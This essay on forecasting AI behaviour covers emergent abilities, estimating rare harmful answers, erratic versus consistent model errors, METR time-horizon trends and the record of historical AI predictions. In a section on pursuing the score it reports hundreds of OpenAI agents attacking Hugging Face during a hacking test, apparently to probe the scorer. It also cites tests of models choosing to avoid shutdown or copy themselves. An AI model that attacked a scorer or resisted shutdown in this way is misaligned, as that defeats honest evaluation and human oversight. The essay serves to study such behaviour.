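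Some of the suddenness may come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has three digits, and a model's chance of getting each one right is independent of the others. If that chance is 20 per cent, the model gets the whole answer right 0.8 per cent of the time. A chance of 43 per cent per digit raises this to 8 per cent, and 93 per cent raises it to 80 per cent. Someone who scored each digit would see progress well before someone who counted only perfect answers. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many sudden jumps become smooth curves when researchers give partial credit.

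This weakens the contrast but doesn't remove it, because forecasters can track progress in addition only if they have thought to test it. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found inputs that made it generate text on any topic. The makers could not have predicted this from the scaling law.

### Rare answers among many prompts

A company may test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to people who send billions a day. A harmful answer too rare to show up in the test is then almost certain to appear eventually.

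In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to estimate the risk of rare harmful answers from a test that produced none. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that it nearly always refuses might still get a harmful answer once in a million tries. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each test prompt, either from the probabilities the model assigns to words or by repeating the prompt many times. They then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to larger numbers of prompts.

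In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts gets a harmful answer once in 10^6 tries, and the worst of 1,000 prompts does so once in 10^5. The exponent falls by a sixth, from 6 to 5. Under the method's assumptions, it keeps falling by a sixth with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | one in a million |
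| 1,000 | 5 | one in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.17 | about one in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.47 | about one in 3,000 |

The forecaster doesn't know what the worst of the 100,000 prompts will say. He knows only roughly how dangerous it will be.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from a small part of each set and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. In a broader set of comparisons, some of which started from only 100 prompts, 72 per cent were.

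A factor of ten is a generous margin, since a forecast of one in 1,000 counts as accurate if the truth is anywhere from one in 100 to one in 10,000. But the method, which is based on the worst prompts, did better than a simpler one that fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts. It underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. Underestimates are more serious than overestimates here because they make developers too confident.

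The researchers also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as various kinds of assistant, in fields such as sales and medicine. They gave it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average. They were off by 14 points in the cases where forecasts matter most, when no instructions in the small test made the bad option the likelier one. A model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

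These results are good evidence that people can foresee how often something will happen without foreseeing when. But the forecasts rely on later prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts, and people who attack a released model change their prompts until one works. As with addition, someone also has to name the harmful behaviour before anyone can estimate how rare it is.

### Consistent and erratic mistakes

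A forecaster may also want to know what kind of mistakes future systems will make. A kitchen scale that always shows 10 grams too much makes a consistent error. One that shows 10 grams too much half the time and 10 grams too little the other half is right on average but erratic. Both scales have an average squared error of 100. In general, average squared error is the sum of the squared bias, which measures consistent error, and the variance, which measures erratic error.

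In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of language models' error is erratic rather than consistent. They call this share "error-incoherence", and it runs from 0 when the error is entirely consistent to 1 when it is entirely erratic. They gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety, generally at least 30 times each. The erratic share grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

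Models reason for longer about hard questions, so the researchers also compared different answers to the same question. A larger share of the error was erratic in answers that took more than the median amount of reasoning than in the rest, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Averaging several answers reduced the erratic part of the error, but averaging does not remove errors that are the same every time.

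Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family had a smaller erratic share of error on easy questions and tended to have a larger one on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The erratic share can rise even as a model becomes less erratic, if the consistent part of its error shrinks faster. For example, if enlarging a model cuts the consistent part from 80 to 10 and the erratic part from 20 to 15, the erratic share rises from 20 to 60 per cent.

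Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs' failures at complex tasks will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post responding to the paper, objects that they blur the difference between their technical meaning of "incoherence" and the ordinary one.

The objection is strong, because the erratic share of a system's errors is an unreliable guide to whether it has a goal. A saboteur might answer four-option questions by always picking one of the three wrong answers at random. His purpose never changes, but under squared error, one of several measures in the paper, a third of his error counts as erratic. The share is half for someone who guesses at random among all four options. A strong chess player also varies her moves while always trying to win.

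Hägele and colleagues also argue in the paper that systems that reliably pursue one fixed goal are a vanishingly small part of all the systems that change over time, so they don't expect AIs to behave this way "without considerable effort". But developers make that effort when they reward models for completing tasks. The argument has the same gap as the counting arguments about scheming, because training doesn't pick a system at random.

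The researchers make an exception that is more important for forecasting. They believe the tasks in their experiments rewarded what people actually wanted, but they worry that if developers train a system on a badly chosen objective, consistent errors will come to dominate as the system becomes more capable.

### Pursuing the score

People have long expected AIs to pursue a measure of success instead of the purpose behind it. In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues gave the example of a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its vision.

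In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from another group to examine the agents' reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have attacked mainly to understand the scorer, the program that marked the test, rather than to steal the answers.

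This fits the old forecast, because the scorer was the measure of success. But judging motives from written reasoning is hard. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

It is less clear that the forecast could have failed. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh recommended restating a prediction so that some observation could prove it wrong. They applied this to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, who argued that even an AI built only to play chess would try to protect itself and gain resources. They thought it nearly certain that AIs *could* develop such drives, but the claim that AIs very probably *would* depended on further assumptions, for example that the AIs' goals would be simpler than human morality.

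The claim that some AI will one day pursue its score is also about what could happen. Companies run so many agents that even a very rare behaviour will turn up eventually. A year without such an incident can't refute the claim, although a single incident can confirm it.

METR's finding about motives was also a weak test of the forecast. The forecast would have fitted equally well if the agents had wanted the answers, because they would still have been pursuing a good score without the skill it was supposed to measure. But it would have been wrong about these agents if, for example, they had wanted money or had attacked for no consistent reason.

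A forecast that included a rate would be easier to test. Suppose someone predicts that agents with a task they can't complete will try to tamper with the scorer in at least 5 per cent of runs. If researchers observed 100 independent runs without seeing this, they would have strong evidence against the prediction, because a true rate of 5 per cent would produce that result only 0.6 per cent of the time. The researchers would have to count the runs in which agents simply admitted failure, which news reports leave out.

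The incident is some evidence against the view that AI failures will look mostly like accidents, because hundreds of agents were working towards the same end. Hägele and colleagues can answer that they made an exception for badly chosen objectives and called for more research on systems that exploit their rewards. The exception is reasonable, but it makes their forecast harder to refute, because someone could blame almost any consistent failure on a badly chosen objective.

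### Trends that changed speed

It can be easier to see when a numerical forecast has failed. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people need. In a 2025 paper METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had been doubling every 207 days, or about seven months. In January 2026 METR updated its tasks and again estimated a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period since 2019, but only 89 days for models released since 2024 (METR 2026).

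If a model can do tasks that take people an hour, at the slower rate it could do tasks that take 3.4 hours after one year and about 12 hours after two. At the faster rate, it could do tasks that take 17 hours after one year and almost 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks, after two.

METR had acknowledged in 2025 that progress might have sped up, although it had only a few recent models to go by. The general forecast of exponential growth has held up so far, but anyone who relied on the seven-month figure would have badly underestimated recent models. The long-run figure hardly changed because it averages the fast years with the slow ones. The trend may be hard to check from here on. METR (2026) reported that models had nearly saturated even its enlarged set of tasks, so it needs longer ones to measure stronger systems.

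Experts have made similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and from people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Like METR's seven-month figure, this was an error about the general pace of progress, so general forecasts can be wrong too.

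Experts have also been too optimistic. In 1955 the organisers of a summer conference at Dartmouth College proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. The work was far harder than they expected. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when AI would match humans. The predicted dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years, and experts' dates were as scattered as non-experts'. More than a third of the forecasters expected AI to reach this level 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction.

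Armstrong and colleagues had more success checking the predictions for 2009 in a book that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 1999. They divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge as many as they could. Of the statements they assessed, the volunteers rated 42 per cent as true or weakly true and 46 per cent as false or weakly false, and couldn't classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues found this impressive because many of the statements were specific. A review that Kurzweil himself commissioned gave him a score of 102 out of 108.

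Kurzweil based his predictions on a general trend, the exponential growth of computing power, which continued. He was much less reliable about which products people would have and how they would use them. Armstrong and colleagues recommend trusting his model more than his judgement, and they think the same applies to experts in general. People judge best when they soon learn whether they were right, which rarely happens with predictions about AI that nobody has built yet.

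However, how far a trend can be trusted depends on the reasons for expecting it to continue. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish progress that needs only steady work from progress that needs a new idea. Many engineers making small improvements can produce a fairly regular trend, but nobody can extrapolate the date of a new idea. They suggest asking whether a trend would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. The growth of computing power probably would have, since it continued through several changes of technology. The seven-month doubling time looks more fragile, because doubling has been much faster for models released since 2024.

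It is also hard to tell in advance which forecasters to trust. The Dartmouth organisers included Claude Shannon and other leading researchers, and they had broken the problem into sensible parts. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy and predicted that its early successes would lead to disappointment. Armstrong and colleagues think that a reasonable person at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group more. Dreyfus was right about much of what the group had missed, such as how hard it would be for computers to handle the ambiguity of human language. But he also suggested that digital computers might be close to their limits, and in 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion.
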